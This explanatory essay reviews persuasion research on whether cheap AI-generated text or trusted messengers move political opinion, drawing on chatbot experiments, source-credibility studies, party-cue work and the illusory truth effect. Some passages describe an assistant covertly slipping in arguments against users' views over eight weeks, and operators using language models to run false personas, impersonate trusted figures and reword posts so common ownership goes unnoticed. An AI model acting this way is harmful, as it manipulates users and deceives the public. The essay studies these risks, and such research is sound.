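# Cheap persuasive text and trusted messengers: which shifts political opinion, and what AI changes

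## What is being compared, and how is opinion change measured?

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think about a policy, a party or a candidate. Research on it usually separates the message (the facts and arguments) from the source (the person, group, institution or machine that the audience believes the message comes from). Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made messages very cheap to produce. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, used adverts on Meta's platforms to draw people into conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and the computing cost about five cents a conversation. Trust takes longer to build, because a reader's confidence in a friend, a local doctor or a party leader usually rests on years of contact.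 How much AI changes political persuasion therefore depends partly on whether people are persuaded more by the text or by their trust in its source.

### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that cheap text moves opinion through its volume (how many messages go out), its reach (how many people receive one) and its content. If so, the same words should have about the same effect whoever appears to have sent them, better arguments should persuade more than worse ones, and sending more messages should move more people. The rival hypothesis is that people respond mainly to source credibility, meaning how expert and trustworthy they think the source is. If so, changing the name on an unchanged text should alter its effect a good deal, and extra messages from strangers should add little.

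An experiment can separate the effect of a message from the effect of its source by keeping one the same and varying the other. Chen and colleagues ran a limited version of this test. They gave a chatbot the same persuasive task in every conversation but had it introduce itself to some participants as a human and to others as an AI. The estimated difference in opinion change between the two groups was 0.00 points on a five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.033. This is evidence against the narrow hypothesis that people discount messages because they come from a machine. It provides little evidence about the stronger hypothesis that trusted messengers are more persuasive, because the chatbot never posed as a source participants already knew and relied on, such as a friend, a creator they follow or a figure in their community.

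Both hypotheses can also be true at once, and AI lets an operator combine them by using generated text to create an apparent messenger. The same software that writes arguments can write a biography for a false persona, an invented identity presented as a real person or organisation. The operator can also use it to impersonate someone the audience already trusts, or to keep up weeks of friendly conversation before raising politics. So if messengers turned out to matter far more than arguments, that alone would be little reason to worry less about AI.

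### How a persuasion experiment works

A randomised experiment is a better way to measure how a message changes opinion than asking people to rate how persuasive it seems. Chen and colleagues criticise OpenAI for relying on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, since perceived persuasiveness rarely matches actual opinion change.

For their own first study, in December 2024, they recruited 5,198 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The control group watched a video on an unrelated subject. The second group watched a teacher explain for three minutes why undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition. The third discussed the question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, which argued the same side. Everyone then answered three policy questions on a five-point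 scale of agreement, and 3,412 of them answered again five weeks later.

Because people were randomly assigned to groups, the groups should differ on average only in what they saw or read. The persuasive effect is the difference in opinion between people who received a message and the control group. Many experiments also ask the opinion questions before the message. Comparing each person's answers before and after removes much of the noise, but the control group is still needed because answers also change with the news and from being asked twice.

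The chatbot moved people 0.363 scale points towards the pro-immigrant position and the teacher's video moved them 0.349, a difference easily explained by chance. This result comes from older models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* and found that they outperform standard campaign adverts.

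Researchers report effects in two main units. Percentage points measure the difference between groups in the share of people who hold a view. For example, right after the message, about 13 more people in every hundred supported in-state tuition than in the control group. Standard deviations measure how widely answers spread around their average, and dividing an effect by that spread lets researchers compare questions with different scales. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports both units for a field experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. One openly persuasive chatbot conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, which was about half a point on a five-point scale and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no version of one question. Eight weeks with an assistant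 that slipped in arguments against the user's view shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point.

Even within one dataset, the choice of unit can change how much of an effect appears to last. A percentage-point measure of support ignores anyone who moves from strong to mild opposition but fully counts anyone who moves from neutral to mild support. In the tuition study, 57% of the chatbot's effect in scale points remained after five weeks (0.206 of 0.363). In percentage points, the effect fell from about 13 to about 5, so less than 40% remained. Some of that gap may arise because the scale averages three questions, while the percentages describe one.

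Opinion is also an imperfect stand-in for behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots urge British adults to support and sign real petitions. In the second of their two studies, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. But the chatbot versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gained the most signatures, and the two effects showed no detectable correlation across conditions. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from existing supporters. The messages or messengers that change opinion most may therefore not be the ones that help a campaign most on polling day.

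### From one person's shift to a total

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers paid people to read, watch or talk. Outside experiments, a message first has to get someone's attention. This is central to the political scientist John Zaller's account of public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, a person must receive a message, by encountering and understanding it, and then accept it. When a pollster later asks a question, the person forms an answer from whichever accepted ideas come to mind most easily.

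*Testing the RAS Model*, a study of the 1988 Canadian election, explains that reception depends mainly on political awareness, so people who follow politics closely receive far more of what campaigns send. Acceptance depends on what people already believe. *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a course handout, describes a version in which people resist arguments that clash with their political leanings, but only if they know enough to notice the clash. So campaigns most easily reach people who are often the best equipped to resist their arguments, while those who are easiest to sway seldom pay attention.

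The theory also gives messengers a role. In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, Zaller (2012) describes citizens who face a confusing number of issues and borrow the positions of the political figures they most trust. Twenty years after his original book, he considers its core model sound but thinks it overstated leaders' influence. Citing research by Gabriel Lenz, he adds that partisans often repeat their party's position in surveys but give it little weight when they vote.

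Putting the steps together gives the total effect of a campaign:

lasting change = people sent the message × chance that each receives it × average shift among those who do × share of the shift that persists

The first two terms multiplied together are the campaign's reach. With invented figures:

| Campaign | People sent the message | Chance of receiving it | Average shift | Share that persists | Lasting change |
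|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from unknown accounts | 1,000,000 | 5% | 1 point | 40% | 200 people |
| Ten times as many posts, in a more crowded feed | 10,000,000 | 1% | 1 point | 40% | 400 people |
| Local figures talking to people they know | 20,000 | 60% | 4 points | 50% | 240 people |

In this example, posting ten times as much only doubles the result, because attention does not grow with the supply of text. The local figures produce the same result as the first campaign with a fiftieth of the audience. These numbers are invented, and different ones could reverse the order, so the disagreement between the two hypotheses is largely about what the real numbers are.

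Chen and colleagues advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 73 (under 1%) made at least two statements to the chatbot. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, if those conversations caused a lasting shift of five points, about 57,000 votes. The projection assumes that people who answer an advert are as persuadable as paid survey-takers, which the researchers doubt.

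Velez and colleagues did the same calculation in reverse. Their figure of 0.034 standard deviations is the effect across everyone given the covertly persuasive assistant, including the many who never saw an argument from it. Being given that assistant raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives 0.068 standard deviations for the people the covert persuasion reached, assuming the assistant could change minds only through such conversations. This is still about a fifth of the effect of one open conversation. The covert effect is smaller partly because many people never saw an argument, but more because brief asides did little to persuade those who did.

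The third term of the formula refers to people who receive the message in ordinary life, but a paid experiment measures the average shift among all participants, including many who would never have noticed the message outside the experiment. Zaller's two steps suggest that the people who do notice are often harder to persuade. If so, using the experiment's figure in the formula overstates what a campaign achieves.

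### How much a source's word should count

Nothing so far explains why an identical sentence should persuade more from one source than from another. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, offers an explanation. When the evidence is somebody's word, the rule takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(source says it if true) / P(source says it if false)

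The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a belief of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The likelihood ratio is the chance that a source would make the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would make the claim if it were false. A source that is equally likely to make the claim either way has a ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's belief.

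Suppose a reader gives a 40% chance to the claim that a new tax would raise local rents. A trusted source would make this claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. Hearing it from that source multiplies the reader's odds by 0.8/0.2, or 4, from 0.67 to 2.67, which raises belief to about 73%. For a weak source, the probabilities are 0.55 if the claim is true and 0.45 if it is false, so the odds are multiplied by only 1.22 and belief rises to about 45%.

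Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how such ratios arise from doubts about reliability. The reader averages over the possibilities that the source is reliable and that it is not. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann suggested a simple version in which a reliable source reports the truth and an unreliable one asserts the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. If the reader thinks a source 60% likely to be reliable, the chance that it asserts a true claim is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the chance that it asserts a false one is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These are the probabilities for the trusted source above; the weak source is one the reader thinks only 10% likely to be reliable.

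In this account, credibility and content multiply, which limits how far a doubtful source can persuade. However impressive the studies it reports, it cannot lift the reader above 45%, because the reader has only its word that the studies exist. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, distinguishes judging a speaker from judging an argument whose premises the listener can assess directly. The limit does not apply to facts that readers can check or already half know, because they can accept those facts without trusting the source. If cheap text persuades without a trusted messenger, this is the most likely way it does so, although Goldman also stresses that laypeople cannot check many of an expert's premises.

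Seven weak sources can together shift belief about as much as one trusted source, if they speak independently. The reader multiplies their ratios, and belief rises from 45% after the first source to 73% after the seventh. Goldman's example of sources that aren't independent is a guru with slavish followers. Once the guru has made a claim, a follower will repeat it whether it is true or false, so the follower's ratio is 1 and no number of followers adds any weight. The same holds for followers who repeat only 80% of the guru's claims, as long as they repeat true and false ones at the same rate. To add weight, a second source needs some chance of catching the first one's mistakes, for example as a separate eyewitness or as a critic who has tested the reasons.

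False personas attack exactly this condition. An operator who runs seven accounts has one opinion to offer, and the accounts make it look like seven. What an ideal reader should believe after all seven have spoken depends on who the reader thinks is behind them:

| What the reader thinks about the seven accounts | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| Seven independent weak sources | 73% |
| A 10% chance that one weak source runs them all | 49% |
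| One weak source certainly runs them all | 45% |
| One operator runs them and would post the claim true or false | 40% |

The second row shows how much a little suspicion weakens the effect of false personas. Seven independent sources of this quality would all assert a claim less than 2% of the time, even if it were true, while accounts with one owner always agree, so unanimity is a sign of common ownership. An operator therefore gains from false personas only by keeping suspicion close to zero. Identical wording would reveal the shared owner, but a language model can phrase every post differently at almost no cost.

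In the same model, impersonation takes fewer messages, since one message in a trusted name has the same effect as seven from strangers. Building trust through repeated contact takes longer. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, explain that belief in a source should rise when it says something plausible and fall when it says something implausible, and people in their experiments did adjust this way. In the coin-toss version, a source that starts at 10% reliability and makes five separate statements, each of which the reader already thinks 90% likely, ends at about 68%. That makes it more credible than the trusted source in the example, though it has told the reader little new. A wary reader would object that a manipulator picks safe statements on purpose, which the coin-toss model leaves out.

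This model describes how an ideal reasoner would treat testimony, and it covers only claims that can be true or false. Opinions about immigration or taxes also rest on values, and likelihood ratios don't apply to those. The model has done fairly well in tests on factual and practical claims. Hahn and colleagues found that source and evidence reinforced each other in students' judgements of everyday arguments, as multiplication predicts. In *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025), the model's predictions accounted for about 86% of the variation in how far office workers expected advice in an email to sway a colleague. However, those participants were judging invented exchanges between other people and were told how reliable the sender was. Collins and colleagues say only that people conform to the norms "to some extent".

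People seem to depart furthest from the ideal when judging whether sources are independent. Psychologists have found readers to be as confident in a conclusion when several reports took it from one primary source as when several independent sources support it. If the same is true in politics, an operator hardly needs disguises, because open repetition could have much of the effect that the model attributes only to false personas.

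## How much does it matter who delivers a political message?

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, ran an early test of a messenger's influence by giving Yale history students the same articles attributed to different sources. Each student read a booklet of four short articles on disputes of the day, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, with a supposed author or publication named at the end of each. Some students saw the submarine article attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the class considered trustworthy. Others saw it attributed to *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper, which about 1% considered trustworthy.

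Five days earlier, the students had answered questions on the same subjects in what they thought was a national opinion survey. They answered again right after reading the articles and once more, without warning, four weeks later. Only 61 students came to class on all three days, which left 244 readings to analyse, half under trusted names and half under distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss counted the readings that moved a student towards the article's position and subtracted those that moved a student away, which gave a net 23.0% of readings under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted names.

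Students took in the facts about equally well whether the article carried a trusted or a distrusted name, answering 84% of quiz questions correctly in the first case and just under 82% in the second. But they were less willing to accept the article's conclusion when they distrusted the name. Among students who already agreed with an article, 72% thought its conclusion was justified under a trusted name, compared with 51% under a distrusted one.

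The gap varied widely by subject. On submarines, the net movement was 36% for Oppenheimer and zero for *Pravda*. On whether television would close cinemas, a film-gossip columnist produced slightly more movement than the business magazine *Fortune*. With about 30 readings in each of these groups, chance could explain much of the variation.

Hovland and Weiss also had no group that read the articles unsigned, so they could not tell whether trusted sources had made the articles more persuasive or distrusted sources had made them less so, though they leaned towards the second explanation. This gap is important for cheap text because readers mostly have no opinion of an unknown account. Such an account loses little by being unknown if the effect comes mainly from distrust, but it is much less persuasive than a trusted source if the effect comes mainly from trust.

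### Does the source's advantage last?

Four weeks later, the trusted names had lost their lead.

| Net movement towards the article's position | Trusted names | Distrusted names |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after reading | 23.0% | 6.6% |
| Change over the next four weeks | −10.7 points | +7.4 points |
| After four weeks | about 12% | about 14% |

Hovland had seen something similar in wartime research on army films and called it the sleeper effect, in which a message from a doubtful source gains influence over time. He and Weiss suggested that people remember the content but stop connecting it with whoever said it, so they lose their reason to reject it. Herbert Kelman and Hovland tested this in 1953 by reminding some listeners, weeks later, who had spoken, and the trusted speaker's advantage returned among them.

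Later psychologists doubted the effect, for reasons visible in the table. The two groups converged, but that could have happened simply because the trusted source's effect wore off. More surprisingly, agreement with the distrusted source rose, by a net nine readings out of 122. The significance test that Hovland and Weiss reported was for the difference between the groups, so it is weak evidence for the rise itself. In 1974, Paulette Gillig and Anthony Greenwald ran seven experiments designed to produce such a rise and found none. Anthony Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues did produce it in 1988, but only when people attended closely to the arguments and learned afterwards why they should distrust them.

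A source's advantage can shrink within weeks, but a discredited message seldom grows more persuasive. Hovland and Weiss expected the advantage to last when people think of the communicator and the position together. Party leaders seem to fit that description on their best-known issues.

### When people rely on the source and when they weigh the argument

In the 1980s, the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model to explain why a source matters a lot in some settings and hardly at all in others. Elaboration is how much thought a person gives to the content of a message. It depends on motivation, such as having something at stake, and on ability, such as the time and knowledge to follow the argument. People with both take what the model calls the central route. They examine the reasons, so only strong arguments persuade them. People who lack motivation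 or ability take the peripheral route and rely on a shortcut, such as assuming that experts are usually right.

A 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman shows the two routes. Students heard a recorded case for making everyone pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. Some believed the exam would start the next year and apply to them, while others believed it was ten years away. The researchers also varied the strength of the arguments and their supposed source, which was either a commission led by a Princeton professor or a class at a local high school. Students who expected to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who expected to graduate before it began responded mainly to the source.

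Most political messages resemble the exam that is ten years away, because one voter's opinion on tariffs has almost no effect on that voter's life. If the model is right, sources should therefore matter a lot in politics. In *Credibility as a double-edged sword*, Vaccari and colleagues (2025) describe how people exploit this reliance on sources by attributing false information to a reputable one. They consider this form of deception common and surprisingly little studied.

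The source also affects careful readers. Knowing who is speaking before they read tends to influence what they think of the arguments, while finding out afterwards mainly affects how confident they are in the thoughts they have already had. The full model thus allows a source to matter at every level of attention, through different mechanisms. This makes the model more realistic but also hard to refute, since a researcher who finds a source effect among attentive people can always attribute it to one of the other mechanisms.

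Chanthika Pornpitakpan's review of five decades of experiments, *The Persuasiveness of Source Credibility* (2004), concludes that highly credible sources generally persuade more than less credible ones, but that credibility becomes a liability under some conditions. She groups those conditions by source, message, channel, receiver and "destination", the kind of effect the message is meant to have. Researchers had focused mostly on the message and the receiver.

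High credibility can backfire with an audience that already agrees. Brian Sternthal, Ruby Dholakia and Clark Leavitt found in 1978 that a moderately credible speaker could strengthen such an audience's views more than a highly credible one could. They proposed that listeners feel more need to supply their own arguments when their side has a weak advocate than when it has an expert, and that people find their own arguments convincing.

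### How source effects compare with the effects of style

Anyone writing a persuasive message also has to decide how to put it. The communication researchers Daniel O'Keefe and Hans Hoeken examined 30 such decisions, including whether to stress gains or losses, whether to tell a story, and whether to mention the other side's case. Their review drew on 1,149 studies with 280,591 participants, according to Utrecht University's *Is there a golden formula for designing the most persuasive message?*

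For the typical decision, the option that did better on average had an advantage equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10, or roughly 0.2 standard deviations. But O'Keefe and Hoeken's prediction intervals, the ranges in which the next similar study's result should fall 95% of the time, usually ran from below zero to above it. A writer who picks the option that wins on average will therefore sometimes pick the worse one. Narrowing the comparison to particular audiences or circumstances did not make the results much more consistent.

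Hovland and Weiss's result can be put on roughly the same scale by counting each reading that moved a student towards the article as one and every other reading as zero. The gap between trusted and distrusted names is then at most about 0.47 standard deviations, about twice the advantage from a typical choice of style. But Hovland and Weiss picked names from opposite ends of the range of trust, so a campaign choosing between two ordinary spokespeople should expect a smaller difference.

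O'Keefe and Hoeken's figures compare one version of a message with another, so they aren't evidence that messages don't work. If a story moves opinion by 10 points and a set of statistics moves it by 11, both are highly effective, but the choice between them hardly matters. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* measures the effects of the messages themselves, for ten well-known strategies tested on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects differed little between Democrats and Republicans. None of the ten increased donations to environmental causes.

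If most message styles persuade about equally well, and the best one changes unpredictably from case to case, a language model's ability to restyle an argument adds little on its own. Whoever uses the model would have to test the versions on real people to find the most persuasive one, or improve something other than style, such as the facts in the message.

### Party endorsement against policy content

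The sources in these experiments lent credibility to a text. When the source is a political party, voters also learn from its support whether a policy fits their values. A party cue is information about where a party or its leader stands. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003) is the best-known demonstration of how strong these cues can be.

Cohen recruited students with firm political views and showed each of them a made-up newspaper report on a state welfare plan. One version of the plan was more generous than any real American programme, paying a family with one child almost $800 a month and adding full medical insurance, food stamps and college tuition. The other was harsher than any real programme, with $250 a month, partial insurance and a limit of eighteen months. Cohen also varied the politics. Half the students read that 95% of Democrats in the House of Representatives and 10% of Republicans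 supported the plan, and the other half read the reverse. These are the average ratings that 72 students gave, on a scale from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour):

| Students and plan | Democrats support it | Republicans support it |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals, generous plan | 5.22 | 3.75 |
| Liberals, harsh plan | 5.70 | 2.55 |
| Conservatives, generous plan | 2.38 | 6.13 |
| Conservatives, harsh plan | 3.00 | 4.86 |

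Liberals rated the harsh plan highly when Democrats supported it, and conservatives rated the lavish plan even more highly when Republicans supported it. Switching which party supported a plan changed the average rating by 2.3 points among liberals and 2.8 among conservatives. Overall, a plan's generosity did not shift ratings in the direction the students' ideology would predict.

Cohen unexpectedly found that both groups of students liked a plan better when it seemed out of character for the party behind it. One explanation Cohen considers is that people trust a source more when it speaks against its usual leanings. This fits the Bayesian model of testimony, since a party has less reason to make such a claim falsely.

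In a second experiment, with 54 liberal students, some saw either a generous or a harsh welfare plan with no mention of either party. They preferred the generous plan, rating it 4.75 and the harsh one 3.31. Party labels reversed that order, with the harsh plan scoring 5.00 when Democrats supported it and the generous plan 3.20 when Republicans did. Students who said they knew a lot about welfare followed their party as readily as the rest.

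A party cue can influence people even when they think carefully, by changing what they believe they are judging. The elaboration likelihood model suggests instead that students saw the party label and stopped reading, but Cohen found little support for this in a third experiment, with 31 conservatives. Students who knew the parties' positions reported reading just as closely as those who didn't, and they remembered almost as many details of the plans (9.8 against 10.1). In a fourth experiment, students who learned that their party supported a plan formed a different picture of what it would do and which moral values it served.

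Few of the students noticed that the endorsement had influenced them. In the first experiment, they rated the influence of the proposal's details on their opinion at 5.7 out of 7, and the influence of a typical Democrat's or Republican's views at 3.3. A survey that asks people whether an endorsement swayed them will therefore miss much of its effect.

In the main experiments, the reports also quoted politicians, so the students received arguments along with the party's endorsement. A Democrat in favour, for instance, said the plan would ease the burden on the poor. Cohen ran a further test with 29 liberals, using percentages of support and no quotations. News that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered its rating by 1.13 points, compared with 1.55 in the second experiment, where the report included quotations. Most of the effect seems to come from the party's position, though samples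 this small give only a rough estimate.

Cohen's experiments also covered only one issue, using unfamiliar plans and students chosen for their strong views. Party influenced the students more than content did, but "content" here meant the size of the benefits. Cohen did not test whether a good argument for or against a plan would have changed anyone's opinion.

### When policy content counts for more

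Research on larger and more varied groups gives content a bigger role. The political scientist John Bullock pointed out in 2011 that many studies of party cues could not have detected an effect of content, because the researchers changed the party's position but not the policy. He varied both in two experiments. Even a modest description of a policy affected people's attitudes at least as much as the cues did, and the cues did not make people think less about the policy. Bullock argues that voters so often seem to follow their party because they rarely see such descriptions outside experiments.

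Adam Berinsky's result fell between Cohen's and Bullock's. In his survey of 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea, party mattered more than content, but content still had a substantial effect. Changing the two parties' position from united opposition to united support raised public support by 12 to 22 percentage points. Changing the stated reasons and the expected casualties moved it by 5 to 12 points.

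Familiarity seems to explain part of the disagreement. In another experiment, described in a 2019 article for the London School of Economics (LSE), party cues had less influence when a policy's ideological meaning was plain than when it was unclear. The unclear case was a choice between sales tax and income tax. Democrats supported whichever tax their party backed, but party cues influenced them less once they learned that sales taxes take a larger share of income from the poor than from the rich.

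Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, separated the effects of information and effort, which earlier studies had often mixed together. In two large experiments with American adults, they gave some people more information about a policy and encouraged others to think harder. Information weakened the influence of party cues, but extra thought alone did not. This counts against the simplest account of cues, that people use them to avoid thinking, and it fits Cohen's finding that students who followed their party had read the report carefully. People who think hard about a policy they know little about still have little to go on except the party's position.

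According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party*, a summary of the work, the effect of information varied by issue, and the cause is still unknown. Some people may use the details to judge a policy on its merits, while others may look in them for more clues about what people like them are supposed to support.

How much a person cares about an issue also matters, but less straightforwardly. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, made use of Donald Trump having taken both liberal and conservative positions on many subjects. In 2018 they asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues. Some weeks later they asked for opinions on the same issues, and randomly either said that Trump had taken the liberal side, said that he had taken the conservative side, or didn't mention him. They scored support for the liberal position as 1, opposition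 as −1 and "don't know" as 0.

Among Republicans who did not care about an issue, the liberal cue moved the average by 0.32 in the liberal direction. Among those who cared very much, it moved the average by 0.22. If everyone who moved went straight from opposition to support, 0.22 would mean that 11 in every hundred people changed sides on an issue they considered very important. The margins of error overlap widely, so the size of the drop is uncertain. With the conservative cue, the Republicans who cared most moved furthest. Caring about an issue thus seems to make people less likely to follow a leader who departs from the party's usual line and more likely to follow one who sticks to it. Barber and Pope add that they cannot separate loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the Republican Party.

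### Do arguments still work when a trusted leader disagrees?

Trusted leaders could have more influence than their direct effect suggests if their supporters also stopped listening to the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) tested this possibility in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Joe Biden. The survey covered 24 issues, from tariffs and the estate tax to assisted suicide, and used 48 persuasive messages. Each person answered questions on five of the issues, according to an article by Rand and Tappin for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy.

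On each issue, people were randomly assigned to see their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither, and then gave their opinion on a seven-point scale. On waterboarding, for example, Republicans might learn that Trump supported it. They might also read a paragraph that cited a 2014 Senate report and argued that torture seldom yields reliable intelligence.

The leaders' positions moved opinion, often more than the arguments did. But the arguments had about the same effect whether or not people knew their leader disagreed. This held across issues, demographic groups and types of cue. Rand and Tappin write that they had expected people to be less receptive to the arguments once they knew their leader's view.

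Statisticians call two effects additive when each has the same size whether or not the other is present, and say that they interact when one changes the size of the other. For an experiment like this one, the general formula is:

opinion = baseline + c × cue + m × argument + i × cue × argument

"Cue" is 1 for people who saw the leader's position and 0 for everyone else, and "argument" is 1 for people who saw the argument and 0 for everyone else. The effect of the cue on its own is c, the effect of the argument on its own is m, and i is the interaction between them. The table uses invented figures to show support for the leader's position on a seven-point scale, where the cue adds 0.6 and the argument subtracts 0.3.

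| What people see | Additive (i = 0) | Cue halves the argument's effect (i = 0.15) | Cue cancels the argument's effect (i = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Leader's position | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Opposing argument | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Both | 4.3 | 4.45 | 4.6 |

Only the last row shows whether the argument still works, because the cue on its own is twice as strong as the argument in every column. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand's results resemble the additive column. In that column, people who see both end up at 4.3, which is closer to the leader than where they began. Someone who saw only their final opinions would conclude that they had followed the leader and ignored the argument, but the argument had moved them by its full 0.3. Party cues can therefore dominate public opinion even when arguments keep their full effect.

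Interactions are also much harder to measure than simple effects. With four groups of equal size, the margin of error for the interaction is twice the margin for the argument's average effect. Detecting an interaction half as large as that average effect, with the same reliability, takes sixteen times as many people. Cohen could find an interaction with 54 students only because it was so large that it reversed their preferences. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand collected more than 25,000 answers, so their failure to find an interaction is more informative than it would be in a small study. It does not rule out a small interaction, and Rand concluded that any such interference is "relatively minor, uncommon or may be avoided with ease".

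Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reproduced the main results blind, and the findings held up in several further checks. This guards against mistakes in the analysis but does not test whether the findings would hold with other arguments or in another country.

MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) reports two limits that the original researchers named. Other messages might have produced different results, and the survey gave the leaders' positions without the justifications and talking points that partisan media normally supply. The second limit is more serious for politics outside a survey. A Republican who reads an argument against waterboarding may hear a rebuttal from a favourite commentator the same evening. The experiment did not test how well a message persuades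 people when they also hear arguments for their leader's position.

This appears to conflict with Tappin and McKay's later result. If information weakens a cue's effect, the cue must weaken the information's effect by the same amount. But the 2023 experiment found no such interaction, and the 2026 experiments did. The most likely reason is that the researchers gave people different things to read. A description of what an unfamiliar policy does tells people much of what they would otherwise infer from their party's support, so one partly replaces the other. An argument about whether torture produces good intelligence adds something that Trump's position didn't contain, so it can keep its full effect.

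Unlike Hovland and Weiss, Tappin, Berinsky and Rand also did not vary who made the argument. They compared a leader's position with an argument from somebody else, and did not test whether the same argument would persuade more if the leader made it. Their additive result is therefore compatible with the Bayesian model's prediction that a trusted messenger makes an argument stronger. The arguments also included trusted sources. The waterboarding paragraph relied on a Senate report, and people taking part in a university survey probably assume that such reports exist. People may not assume this when a stranger cites the same report online.

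The relative influence of messengers and arguments could also change over time. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment*, by Tappin and Luke Hewitt, cites an experiment in which newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their initial effect for up to a month. Tappin and Hewitt also give a reason party cues might fade sooner: people who adopt a position because of a label have taken in few reasons that could sustain it later. If they are right, a campaign that depends on an endorsement has to keep reminding voters of it, while a single good argument can keep influencing them for weeks.

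## Does sending more messages change more minds?

A campaign that doubles its output can reach the same people twice as often, reach twice as many people, or have several people, real or invented, make the same case to one reader. These strategies produce such different results that success with one is poor evidence that another will work. For example, repeating a false claim makes people more likely to believe it, but one more leaflet shortly before a general election changes almost nobody's vote.

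### Repeating a claim to the same person

People tend to think a statement is more likely to be true if they have encountered it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In the 1977 experiment that first showed it, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely 60 plausible statements were to be true, in each of three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements were true and some were false, and twenty of them appeared in every session. The average rating of these repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while ratings of new statements stayed about level.

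The usual explanation for why repetition makes a statement more believable is that familiar statements are easier to read, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth. An ideal Bayesian reasoner would not make this mistake, because a source that simply repeats itself adds no evidence. Repetition therefore gives cheap text a way to influence belief without a trusted messenger.

Repetition also works on political claims. Gordon Pennycook, Tyrone Cannon and David Rand found in 2018 that seeing a fabricated headline once made people rate it as more accurate later, even when it carried a fact-checker's warning or clashed with their politics. They found no such effect for absurd statements such as "the Earth is a perfect square". But in 2019 Lisa Fazio, Rand and Pennycook tested statements across the whole range of plausibility and concluded that repetition raises belief in all of them. The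 effect looks smaller at the extremes partly because of how researchers measure it. Someone whose estimate that a claim is true rises from 1% to 2% will still tick "definitely false".

Most experiments on the effect had shown people a statement three times or fewer. Aumyo Hassan and Sarah Barber (2021) went up to 27 times and found that belief kept rising, but by less and less. The curve was roughly logarithmic:

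belief after n exposures = a + b × log₂(n)

Here a is belief after one exposure and b is the gain each time the number of exposures doubles. Going from one exposure to two adds as much as going from 16 to 32. If the curve continued beyond the tested range, a reader who saw a claim a thousand times would gain only about ten times as much belief as one who saw it twice.

*Slopaganda* (2025), an article on propaganda and generative AI, argues that producing propaganda faster and in larger volumes may strengthen illusory truth by repeating the same narratives. The logarithmic curve limits this effect because most of the gain comes from the first few encounters. Extra posts therefore help an operator mainly when they reach people who have seen the claim only once or not at all.

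People can also come to believe a claim without changing their view of a policy. A voter might accept that a new tax would raise rents and still support it for the revenue. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found a similar result when they corrected false statements Donald Trump had made during the 2016 campaign. Trump's supporters became more accurate about the facts, but their opinion of him barely changed. An increase on a truth scale therefore doesn't show an equal shift in political opinion.

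Repeating an argument too often can reduce agreement with the proposal it supports. Cacioppo and Petty (1979) played students a recorded case for higher university spending one, three or five times in a row. Agreement was higher after three hearings than after one, but had fallen by the fifth. They suggested that the first repeats help listeners take in the reasons, but further repeats bore and irritate them, so they look for objections. Five hearings in one sitting are more tedious than five posts spread over a month, so three is not a general limit. Skurka and Keating (2024), in *How repeated exposure to persuasive messaging shapes message responses over time*, write that theories of repeated exposure have mostly failed to specify how negative reactions develop over time.

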